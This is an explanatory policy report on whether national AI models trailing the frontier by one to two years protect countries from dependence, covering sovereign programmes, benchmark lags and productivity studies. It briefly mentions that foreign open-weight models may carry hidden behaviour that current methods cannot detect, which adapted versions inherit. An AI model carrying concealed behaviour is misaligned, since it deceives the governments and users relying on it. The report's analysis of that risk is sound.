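# What a National AI Model One to Two Years Behind the Frontier Can and Cannot Protect Against

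## What a national model is meant to protect against

A national AI model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence system that a government, or companies and universities with government support, build and control in their own country. The strongest systems come from a few companies in the United States and China. Other countries increasingly run offices, factories and public services on those systems, and their governments worry that the suppliers, or the states that regulate them, could exploit that dependence. Building a national model is a popular response. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, counts 184 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Data centres and other infrastructure, rather than models, made up 80 percent of the projects that governments launched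 in the first half of 2026.

The word "sovereign" covers different ambitions. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, from data and skilled workers to the machines that run the models. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London institute Chatham House, uses a looser definition, under which a sovereign AI strategy lets a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. A country that buys its AI abroad gives up sovereignty under the strict definition, but may keep much of it under the looser one if it can influence the AI it buys.

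### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data and slightly adjusts the parameters after each step to improve the model's predictions. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Training a version takes a large cluster of specialised chips for weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, so a country may have enough chips for inference but far too few for training.

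A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Models lose this status as better ones appear, which causes trouble for any government that writes "frontier" into a multi-year plan. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University: "Today's frontier and next year's frontier are different."

Developers offer their models in two main ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters on machines it controls and sells the answers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them.

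Governments of middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with enough money, talent or industry to shape their own AI supply, face this choice most sharply. They can realistically build only a trailing national model, one as capable as frontier models were one to two years earlier.

### Five powers over a dependent country

The most obvious of these powers is cutting off supply. The owner of a closed model can refuse to serve a customer, a country or everyone, either by choice or on its government's orders. Anthropic, a leading US developer, shut off some of its models in June 2026 because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). South Korea's vice science minister Ryu Je-myung cited export controls that were becoming real when he argued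 for domestic models in August 2026, as reported in OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

A provider can restrict access without cutting anyone off. It can raise prices, slow responses, cap how much text a customer may process, or keep its best version for favoured clients. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay that makes the case for national models, describes access as a spectrum and predicts that the controls developers adopt for safety reasons will give governments finer ways to tighten it. If a report relayed in the essay is right, access is already being allocated through diplomacy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly used a trip to Japan to tell the government which Japanese banks would get access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

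Attackers can use an AI model against people who are not customers of its provider. An attacker with a better model than the defender's may find and exploit flaws in the defender's software faster than the defender can fix them. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave cybersecurity threats as one reason for adding a frontier project to the country's existing programme.

A national model is also meant to protect against foreign influence over information. People ask models about history, politics and the news, and the developer decides what a model learns from and which kinds of answer its training rewards. Any foreign developer, Chinese or not, therefore has some influence over what citizens read, and so does any government that can pressure the developer. *Against Comparative Advantage* lists alignment with the values of the Chinese Communist Party among the documented risks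 of Chinese models.

The last threat is outright domination. A state or company might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others despite their resistance. Clancy and Naugle compare generations of AI with generations of combat aircraft, where a small modern fleet would do well against a larger one that is several generations older. They offer no measurements to support the analogy, but it illustrates the fear that having a national model stops helping once a country falls too far behind.

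A check is anything that limits one of these powers, and it may leave the others untouched. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents. No foreign firm can switch that translator off or read what passes through it, but it does not protect the canton against an intruder with a stronger model. A contract with an American company for the best available cyber defence would limit the power to attack but deepen the dependence on supply. Whether a national model protects a country therefore depends on which power is meant, and arguments about it often go wrong when one side is thinking of supply and the other of domination.

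### Training, adapting and hosting

Governments use the phrase "our own model" for three quite different arrangements.

Training from scratch means starting with untrained parameters and choosing all the data. This gives the builder the most control over what goes into the model, but it costs the most. Adapting, or fine-tuning, means training a foreign open-weight model a little further, for instance on the national language or on legal texts. This costs far less, and the adapted model keeps most of the original's ability, along with any flaws or hidden behaviour. Hosting means running a foreign model unchanged on machines at home. This keeps the data in the country, but any other protection depends on who holds the weights. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded, whereas the owner of a closed model can place it in a local data centre and still control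 access to it.

CNAS finds that most national model projects that disclose their starting point adapt an existing model, and that three-fifths of the foreign models they build on are American. Meta's Llama is the most common. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some cases are hard to classify. Kazakhstan, for example, built its AlemLLM with direct technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a proprietary Chinese base. Even so, training from scratch is becoming more common because more governments fear losing their foreign providers, and it now accounts for about 40 percent of model projects.

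South Korea enforces the distinction between the first two arrangements. Its science ministry dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite in the national competition, after finding that the company had fine-tuned overseas models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*. Germany is pursuing home operation alongside its own training. Its government announced a cooperation with the US chip maker Nvidia on 19 October 2026. Patrick Glauner, one of the experts who assessed the plan beforehand in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), welcomed the prospect that German firms would adapt and run the models themselves, but warned against confusing such a partnership with technological sovereignty.

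### The programmes in late 2026

France's best-known developer, Mistral, is a private company with government backing that publishes many of its models as open weights. It now supplies other countries' sovereignty projects, and its models tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common base in the CNAS index. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, has published open-weight Falcon models since 2023. Switzerland's Apertus, which was trained from scratch, is in practical use, for example in Ticino.

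India has eleven sovereign AI projects, more than any other country in the index. Sarvam, a Bengaluru company, showed its model at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026, and more launches followed in November. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* describes EKA-1, with 26 billion parameters, and two much smaller models called Dhīr, which their developer trained from scratch on Google's cloud chips. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the government launched another family on 26 November. Officials present EKA-1 and the Dhīr models as tools for specialised work and for secure sites with no internet connection. That claim is modest and probably appropriate for models of that size.

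The German project, Soofi, set out to build a model of around 100 billion parameters, trained and operated entirely in Europe, as announced in Deutsche Telekom's *European sovereignty* (2025). Its first model, Soofi S, has about 30 billion. Reports conflict on whether it has been released. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported a release in July, while a July copy of the project's own site, Soofi's *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models*, described tests with industrial partners but no general release. In October the editors who introduced the statements by Glauner and colleagues still expected a model "soon". The most likely explanation is that the consortium published the raw base model, which specialists can fine-tune, and held back the versions that can hold a conversation. A larger model, Soofi L, was in training by late July.

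Japan has chosen a company to build its national model, but the model does not exist yet. On 30 June 2026 the economy ministry selected a SoftBank-led group for up to 1 trillion yen in support, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. The group, a new company called Noetra, is carrying out what *Against Comparative Advantage* calls the National Foundation Model Initiative. Its investors include Honda, Sony, Nippon Steel and three large banks. They want a model of roughly one trillion parameters by the end of the decade, with an emphasis on controlling robots and machinery, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*.

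South Korea's open contest to build a national AI model began in June 2025 with the goal of matching at least 95 percent of the performance of leading frontier models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). By August 2026 that goal had slipped, and the ministry had cut the field to LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It expects to name two finalists in February 2027. The government has acknowledged that the landscape changed dramatically, particularly after Claude Mythos appeared, and Lee reports that a separate frontier programme will start in March 2027. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the two can coexist, since if the new programme works, companies and public bodies will probably use its model and ignore the older ones.

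### Four camps

Advisers and officials who agree that the dependence is a problem still disagree about the remedy.

- Build a fallback: *Against Comparative Advantage* would keep access to American frontier models as the priority and maintain a domestic model that can take over when access is severely limited.
- Secure access by agreement: a country ties itself to one of the AI superpowers, an option that *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* sets out, and relies on negotiated terms to keep the models coming.
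- Adopt quickly: Chancellor Friedrich Merz took this line when he asked German business leaders to "open your doors for AI", in the words of CNA's *Germany's Merz urges AI investment ahead of Nvidia deal*, on the view that a country gains most by using AI well, whoever made it.
- Build at the frontier with allies: several middle powers pool their money, chips and researchers in one project, since none of them could keep pace alone.

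### What a national model has to beat

All four camps have to account for open-weight models. A government that downloads a strong one and runs it on its own machines already has a model that no foreign company can switch off, and it hasn't paid for any training. The value of a national model is therefore what it adds beyond the best open-weight model the country could already run itself, and comparing it with having no model at all overstates that value.

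The result of that test depends on the hardware available. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a great deal of hardware, while about two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters. A canton with a few servers and a country with a large data centre have different alternatives, so the same national model may be useful to only one of them.

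South Korea's project shows how hard it is for a national model to match the open-weight models a government could download. The best Korean entry in August 2026 was Motif 3, which scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many ability tests. That placed it about sixth among the world's open-weight models, according to OhmyNews. The ministry eliminated it anyway, citing weaker usability and applicability. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the surviving teams scored 37, 35 and 31. Bae now says the project aims to bring its models closer to the open-weight models in global use, which means that on general ability the government is paying to approach what it could download.

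That does not settle the matter, because a single index is a crude measure and a model can add more than general ability. The ministry rated SK Telecom's model highly for Korean and mathematics, and Upstage has worked with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, as The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) notes. Either could be a real addition, but only if adapting a stronger foreign model would not achieve the same for less. The same doubt applies to Ticino's translator, which outperforms Meta's Llama Scout, a model that was far from the best open-weight model of 2026. A fair test would compare the translator with the strongest model the canton can run, given the same fine-tuning.

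*Against Comparative Advantage* gives several reasons not to rely on open weights, and they vary in strength. One is that companies may stop publishing them. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed, partly on safety grounds, and Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed. This is a serious concern for future versions, but a country would still have the copies it already holds, so the protection a national programme offers starts small and grows with each year that no good new release appears. Another reason is that Chinese models may contain hidden behaviour that current methods cannot reliably detect. A country can remove that risk by training a model from scratch, but not by adapting a Chinese one.

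The essay also objects that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. This supports building a national model only if that model is ahead of the open-weight field. The essay does call for national laboratories to "extend the open-source frontier", but Korea's best entry has not done so.

Inspection may be the most convincing addition so far. Soofi's consortium disclosed its training data as well as its weights, and outsiders who searched the data found questions from GPQA, a science test on which the consortium had been reporting scores. The Decoder reports that the team dropped GPQA from its evaluation and recalculated the results for all 16 models in the comparison, and that the ranking did not change. The builders had missed the error themselves, and outsiders could find it only because they had the data, which most open-weight models are released without.

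## How far behind one to two years is

A model's lag behind the frontier is the time since the best models first reached that model's current level of ability. Its capability gap is the difference between what it and the best model can do today. Either can be large while the other is small.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures a model's lag from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same index. For GLM-5.2, that was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which also scored 51 and had come out 3.4 months earlier. By then the top closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was nine points behind despite its short lag. Fable 5 was unavailable that month, however, and the best model on sale scored 56, which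 left a gap of five points for buyers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### One lag, several gaps

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. It stops being informative once the best models answer nearly all of them correctly, so no single benchmark can cover several years of progress. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the research institute gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

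The technique comes from educational testing, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. A statistical procedure gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on that benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score about half. On a steep benchmark, a small rise in capability turns most failures into successes, so the benchmark soon stops distinguishing between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, fits all these numbers together on one scale, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models' scores link those tests. The scale's unit is arbitrary and only differences are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 20 percent more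 capable than one at 125.

Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, and o1-mini, from September 2024, scored 136.6. A national model that reached GPT-5's level in September 2026 would be 13 months and 17 points behind, and one at o1-mini's level would be two years and about 30 points behind. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than the original GPT-4, from March 2023. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5 is about 146 to 158, so a difference of three or four points between two models could easily be noise, but gaps of 17 and 30 points are much less likely to be.

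The frontier gained about 15 points a year over those two years, so a constant lag produced a roughly constant gap on this scale. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in progress to April 2024, and before then a year's lag was a smaller handicap. Leaders also change more often now. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top of the index for about a year and that the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. A country one year behind today would have missed several changes of leader, whereas in early 2024 it would have missed one.

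METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a very different scale. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons grow by doubling, so a lag in time can be converted into a ratio between two models' horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, while later estimates, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, are about four months. If the doubling time is four months, horizons double three times in one year and six times in two.

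| Lag | Gap on the ECI | Horizon ratio, doubling every 4 months | Horizon ratio, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | about 17 points (13 months) | 8 | about 3.6 |
| Two years | about 30 points | 64 | about 13 |

If the leader has a horizon of 16 hours, then at the faster pace a follower one year behind manages two-hour tasks and a follower two years behind manages 15-minute tasks. At the slower pace, the follower one year behind manages tasks of about four and a half hours, and the one two years behind manages tasks of a little over one hour. The assumed doubling time therefore matters as much as the lag.

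The example also shows how a gap can grow under a constant lag. After another year of four-month doublings, the leader would have a horizon of 128 hours and the one-year follower 16. The ratio is still 8, but the difference has grown from 14 hours to 112, even though the follower's programme has not got worse. This growth does not show up in ECI points, which rise in a roughly straight line, by something like five points each time the horizon doubles.

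Recent horizon readings are a weak basis for any of these ratios. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the model's success rate is 50%, and METR needs both shorter and longer tasks to locate it. The newest models complete most of the longest tasks, so there are few failures to fix the far end of the curve, and a handful of tasks can shift the estimate by hours. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best models of 2026 are already in that range. The factors of 8 and 64 come from extending a trend, and nobody has measured them between a real leader and a real follower.

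### The lag of actual national models

Estimating how many years a national model is behind the frontier requires an index that scored both it and older frontier models on the same version, because scores change a great deal between versions. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored 53 in August 2026, according to a comparison the programmer Simon Willison published that month. By the end of October, it scored 23 on version 5.

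On that newer version, Mistral Large 4, the strongest European model, scores 26, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58, according to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. The lag in time is harder to establish than the gap in scores, because the frontier models of early 2026 have no score on version 5.

Models that appear in several comparisons still allow a rough estimate. Mistral Large 4 scores three points above DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which was level with GLM-5.2 in August. GLM-5.2 was in turn level in June with GPT-5.4, a model from March. That would place Mistral at the frontier of spring 2026, six to eight months before the end of October. The lag could easily be longer. If version 5 contains tasks that GPT-5.4 handled better than the Chinese models did, GPT-5.4 would score well above 23 on it.

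The lag probably varies by type of work too. Raschka (2026), who catalogues the designs of open models, breaks Mistral's result down into 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Some of that spread may just be because the science questions are harder for all models.

For South Korea the usable scores are those of August 2026, which were 47 for Motif 3 and 31 to 37 for the three surviving teams. Motif's 47 is not directly comparable with GPT-5.2's 50, which was scored on version 4.0. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, is a better reference point. It scored 43 on version 4.1 in June, and its ECI of 151.6 is between those of GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Motif 3 falls between Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, which suggests it was five to nine months behind at the time. The three surviving teams scored below Kimi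 K2.6, so they were at least nine months behind, and the weakest may have been well over a year behind. These estimates are based on neighbouring models scored on slightly different versions of the index, and they could be off by a few months.

There is less data for other countries. The leaderboard lists India's Sarvam 105B and Switzerland's Apertus without current scores. The newest Korean models also have no current scores, and Japan has no model to test yet.

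These lags all apply close to a model's release, and the model then falls further behind until its successor arrives. If a government replaces its model once a year and each version is seven months behind on release day, its services run on a model seven to nineteen months behind. Old versions can also stay in use for a long time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, Mistral still offers Medium 3.5, which scores 5 on the same version of the index where Large 4 scores 26. One to two years is therefore a fair description of how far behind many offices would be, even where the developer's best model is closer to the frontier.

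### The lag of open-weight models

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points.

Four months may be slightly too short an estimate, since at 15 points a year the frontier needs about six months to gain 8 points. Part of the mismatch could arise because the frontier advances in jumps. The first closed model to pass a given score usually passes it by some margin, so dating the lag from that model makes it look shorter. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, but it scored 153.5, so a closed model exactly as good as Kimi would have come out even earlier. The lag also depends on the field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for a test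 of visual and spatial reasoning based on furniture assembly, and at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

Even a seven-month lag is shorter than a year. A national model one year behind the frontier on the ECI would be about 9 points below the best open-weight model, and a model two years behind would be about 22 points below it. So a country that trains such a model usually ends up with a weaker model than it could have downloaded.

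The measured scores are consistent with this. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 points, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 both scored 32. Hardware explains less of the gap than it might seem to, at least in the Korean case. Willison reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in August 2026, ahead of Motif 3 and far ahead of the three survivors. It has 27 billion parameters, so it can run on a single server.

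If a European government rules out Chinese models, the French model Mistral Large 4 may be the strongest one it can run itself, because every open-weight model above it on the October leaderboard is Chinese. That is a good argument for Mistral, but it gives a second country little reason to train its own model, since that country could run Mistral Large 4 too.

### Whether the tests mislead

One objection is that benchmark scores make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. A developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. If those outputs cover problems like the ones in public benchmarks, the model's scores will rise faster than its ability on unfamiliar work. Benchmark questions can also leak into the training data, as they did with Soofi.

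If this is a large effect, followers should do worse on new tests than on familiar ones. The furniture test fits that prediction, with a lag of seven months instead of four. So does the fall in DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 53 to 23 when Artificial Analysis changed its tests, while the top scores stayed close to 60. But harder questions could produce the same fall without any distillation, since weaker models lose the most when testers replace the questions that every model can answer. Open-weight developers may also simply have invested less in spatial reasoning.

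If benchmarks overstate what followers can do, every follower is further behind than its score indicates. This would help the case for a national model only if the Chinese developers had relied on distillation more than the national ones, and so had more inflated scores. That is possible, and a country making this argument could check it by testing its own model and a Chinese one on new questions that neither developer has seen.

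The other, stronger objection is that the tests miss what national models are good at. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Intelligence Index as primarily an English-language suite. The company tests 16 languages separately, including Korean, Japanese and Hindi, with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each. It does not test Thai or Kazakh, although Thailand and Kazakhstan both have national projects. A model that picks the right answer out of four may also still write a clumsy letter to a pensioner or misread a local court ruling.

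A national model could therefore be a year behind in English but much closer to the frontier, or even ahead of it, in the work its own government needs. The ministry's high rating of the SK Telecom model's Korean is limited evidence for this. South Korea's contest does not test whether an adapted foreign model would do even better, because its rules exclude such models.

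## Which uses need the best available model

In a threshold use, a model is good enough once it meets a fixed standard. A tax office that uses a model to answer letters about filing deadlines needs correct and readable answers, and those answers are just as useful if another country's tax office gets a better model. In a positional use, a competitor's better model lowers the value of one's own. For example, a bank that uses a model to find mispriced shares profits only if it finds them before other traders do.

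If a use only requires a fixed standard of performance, a trailing national model will eventually meet it and continue to do so. In a positional use, where performance relative to a rival matters, the model may never be good enough because the rival keeps improving too. *Against Comparative Advantage* draws a similar distinction and argues for frontier access on the grounds of national security and winner-take-most markets, where a small lead can grow quickly.

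### Where the distinction gets difficult

The tax office also audits companies, and companies can use AI to find aggressive readings of the tax code. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, warns in *Import Imperatives* that AI-assisted filings and legal challenges could overwhelm an administration without comparable AI. An older model can probably handle the volume, since sorting documents is a threshold use. Sophisticated filings are harder to handle, because the better the company's model is, the better the auditor's has to be.

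In medical triage, which means deciding how urgently each patient needs a doctor, no rival is trying to defeat the model. There is also no obvious point at which the model is good enough, because every additional stroke it catches matters. With an older model, some patients will therefore miss out on help that a newer one would have given them, but they are no worse off when a hospital abroad upgrades. A hospital can reasonably start with an older model if it beats current practice.

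Patients benefit from a new drug whoever discovers it, but companies compete to be first, because the first to patent a molecule can exclude the others. Clinical trials take years whatever model a company uses, but this only partly limits the damage from using an older model, since companies file patents early, during the research where models help most.

Whether software development needs the best model depends on the customer. A ministry's internal booking system only has to work, while a firm that sells accounting software abroad competes with firms that may have faster coding tools. Intelligence agencies have both kinds of use. Translating and sorting intercepted documents is a threshold use, but working out what a foreign service is hiding is positional, because the agency is competing with that service. Cyber defence is also positional, because defenders compete with attackers.

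Trading is the clearest positional case. Leicht points out that high-frequency traders pay for enormous infrastructure to gain microseconds, and he expects similar pressure to spread to whole industries as AI erodes firms' other advantages. That is a big extrapolation from an unusual market, where the fastest trader can take the entire profit on a trade. In shipbuilding, by contrast, a firm with a slightly worse model still has its dock, welders and customers.

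### The case that an older model is enough

*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that models near the frontier are enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, with exceptions in some military fields. ORF Middle East, a research institute, claims that Chinese open-weight models already handle most enterprise workloads at a fraction of the price. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), says that replicating frontier-scale capability is "neither feasible nor necessary" for most countries.

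A model two years behind the frontier may not count as "near the front." Song and colleagues say that most countries need not *build* frontier models, while Tony Blair, in his foreword to the same paper, describes failing to access and apply the best systems as one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. A country could accept both points and conclude that it should rent the best model.

The stronger claim, that an older model is good enough for most government and economic work, assumes three things: that most tasks only require a model to reach a certain threshold of capability, that those thresholds stay fixed, and that organisations' ability to use AI limits its value more than model capability does.

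Most government tasks, such as writing letters, translating, summarising and checking forms, are probably threshold uses. But counting tasks gives each one the same weight, and a country could lose an export industry even if its government does all of these well. Companies also face competition through tasks that look like pure threshold uses. A manufacturer's replies to customers only need to be good, but a competitor whose model lets it write them with half the staff can lower its prices. How much competition depends on having the best model is disputed. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the idea that frontier models are core to all value, and notes that even Leicht now sees some value in Europe's industrial data and expertise.

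The premise that thresholds stay fixed is weaker. The standard for giving a correct filing deadline will be the same next year, but what people expect from a public service can change. Citizens who are used to a commercial assistant that completes their tax return will be unimpressed by a government one that only explains the form. People form these expectations from the foreign products they use at home, so a national model does not set them.

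A good deal of evidence supports the premise about organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said they were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own), up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among respondents from smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Eighty percent of all respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent credited it with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025.

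Models improved a great deal in that year, but the share reporting a profit did not move, as one would expect if the model was not the bottleneck. Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the survey, writes that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's "ability to absorb change". Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* also describes the constraint as organisational, and the Tony Blair Institute expects most of AI's value to come from deploying and adapting it. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* (2026) cites a working paper covering almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that 69 percent of firms used AI, while 89 percent reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years.

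All of this is self-reported, and an executive could easily miss a gain of one or two percent. The bottleneck may also be temporary. About 6 percent of McKinsey's respondents are "high performers", who attribute at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI. Nearly three-quarters of them have fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. They are also about three times as likely as the others to report that cost has limited their use of coding agents. McKinsey's Michael Chui says agentic software development and complex reasoning benefit most from frontier models. If he is right, the quality of the model matters more once an organisation has redesigned its workflows around AI.

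### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a job has 50 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, completes the job with probability p^50, which is about 61 percent when p is 99 percent and about 8 percent when p is 95 percent. Someone reading single answers would hardly notice that four-point difference in reliability, but it has a large effect on long jobs. The stronger model has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, compared with 13 steps for the weaker model.

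Errors often do less damage in real jobs, because someone can check the work along the way. If an official checks each block of ten steps and sends back any faulty ones, the weaker model gets a block right about 60 percent of the time, so it needs 1.7 attempts per block on average. That is about two-thirds more work than a model that never erred would need, while the stronger model needs about a tenth more. The extra work is acceptable where errors are easy to spot, as in software with good automatic tests, but finding a mistake in a legal opinion can take as long as writing the opinion did.

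A lag behind the frontier does the most harm in long jobs that nobody checks until the end, which are also the jobs where automation would save the most labour.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) does not fit this account neatly. It draws on thousands of evaluations in which workers judged AI output on tasks from the labour market. Newer models improved by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks, and across most families of jobs. If errors compounded as in the example, the gains should be small on short tasks and much larger on long ones. This may be because a task that takes a person longer does not always require more steps from a model, which may write a long report in a single step. The result is still some evidence against the view that newer models help only with difficult work.

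### Older and newer models on the same work

The best direct comparison is a randomised trial in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), which gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions, such as evaluating vendor contracts. Each participant got one of 13 models of different ages, or no model. Experienced professionals graded the work, and a high grade doubled the pay. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. Having a model of any age raised basic earnings per minute by 81 percent.

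At that rate, a worker with a one-year-old model needs about 9 percent longer than one with the newest model, and a worker with a two-year-old model needs about 18 percent longer. The average task in the trial, which took 26 minutes, would take about 28 minutes with the one-year-old model and about 31 with the two-year-old model. A ministry can accept that delay, but for a consultancy that competes on price, 18 percent could be more than its profit margin.

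When the models worked alone, a tenfold increase in training compute raised the average quality grade by half a point on a seven-point scale, and the strongest models scored above 6. People working without AI averaged about 3.5. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. An office whose staff rewrite everything would therefore gain little quality from a better model, but this reason to accept an older one would disappear once staff learned to leave good drafts alone.

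The trial covered tasks of 20 to 60 minutes, done with a plain chatbot that lacked the tools agents use. For tasks that needed those tools, the yearly gain was about 5 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which may only mean that a chatbot was unsuited to them. The ceiling on quality did not appear in an earlier trial under the same main title, in which Merali (2024) tested 300 professional translators. There, a tenfold increase in compute raised their grades as well as their speed. The gains were four times larger for less skilled workers, so an office with inexperienced staff may lose more by using an older model.

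Models working alone improve faster than offices do. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on the small tasks researchers use to measure human effort in experiments. GPT-5.4 did 21 percent better than GPT-5, released seven months earlier, and Google's Gemini Pro improved by 22 percent between versions 2.5 and 3.1.

The closest thing to evidence from daily work comes from programmers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared the same developers with and without access to a model that scored higher on benchmarks. An outside event changed their access, which avoids the usual problem that more experienced people adopt new models first. Developers did not merge more pull requests, meaning changes to the code that a project accepts, when they had access to the higher-scoring model. The count does not measure the size or quality of those changes.

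*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports a blind randomised test from September 2025 in which engineers received either standard Gemini or a version fine-tuned for their company's own software work. The tuned version did significantly better on every critical measure of productivity and quality. Engineers with the standard version complained that the quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get the tuned one back. A government might make up for some of its model's lag by tuning it in the same way. However, this experiment compared two versions of the same generation, so the government would want to see a tuned older model tested against an untuned newer one.

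None of these studies took place in a government office. Within that limit, they support using a year-old model for work that people supervise, but they are a poor guide to work that AI agents do alone.

### The frontier premium

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". This premium and the speed of progress define the paper's four scenarios for middle powers. The premium would grow if ever larger amounts of compute kept bringing large gains, and if the leading developers learned to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret. Distillation gives a follower part of the leader's research, which it would otherwise have to do itself, usually with fewer chips.

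The premium has hardly moved on the capability indices, since Epoch AI's two estimates of the open-weight lag differ by only a month. But a gap in points is worth money only if it changes what users achieve, which the indices don't measure. Good evidence of a rising premium would be a repeat of Merali's trial that found a yearly gain of 20 percent instead of 8, companies losing customers to competitors whose only advantage was a better model, or open-weight models falling further behind on new tests. More results like the one on merged pull requests would point to a falling premium, as would companies moving their work to older models without losing quality.

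Prices are a less reliable guide. Chui reports that the cost per token, the unit of text that providers bill for, has fallen but usage has risen even faster. A company's bill can therefore rise because it values the frontier more, or just because its agents produce more text. For short tasks, the price of the best model barely matters. The most expensive model in *Artificial Effort*, Claude Opus 4.5, cost less than two cents per run, while people in online experiments typically earn 25 cents per correct answer. Price matters more for agents, and about one in five McKinsey respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI.

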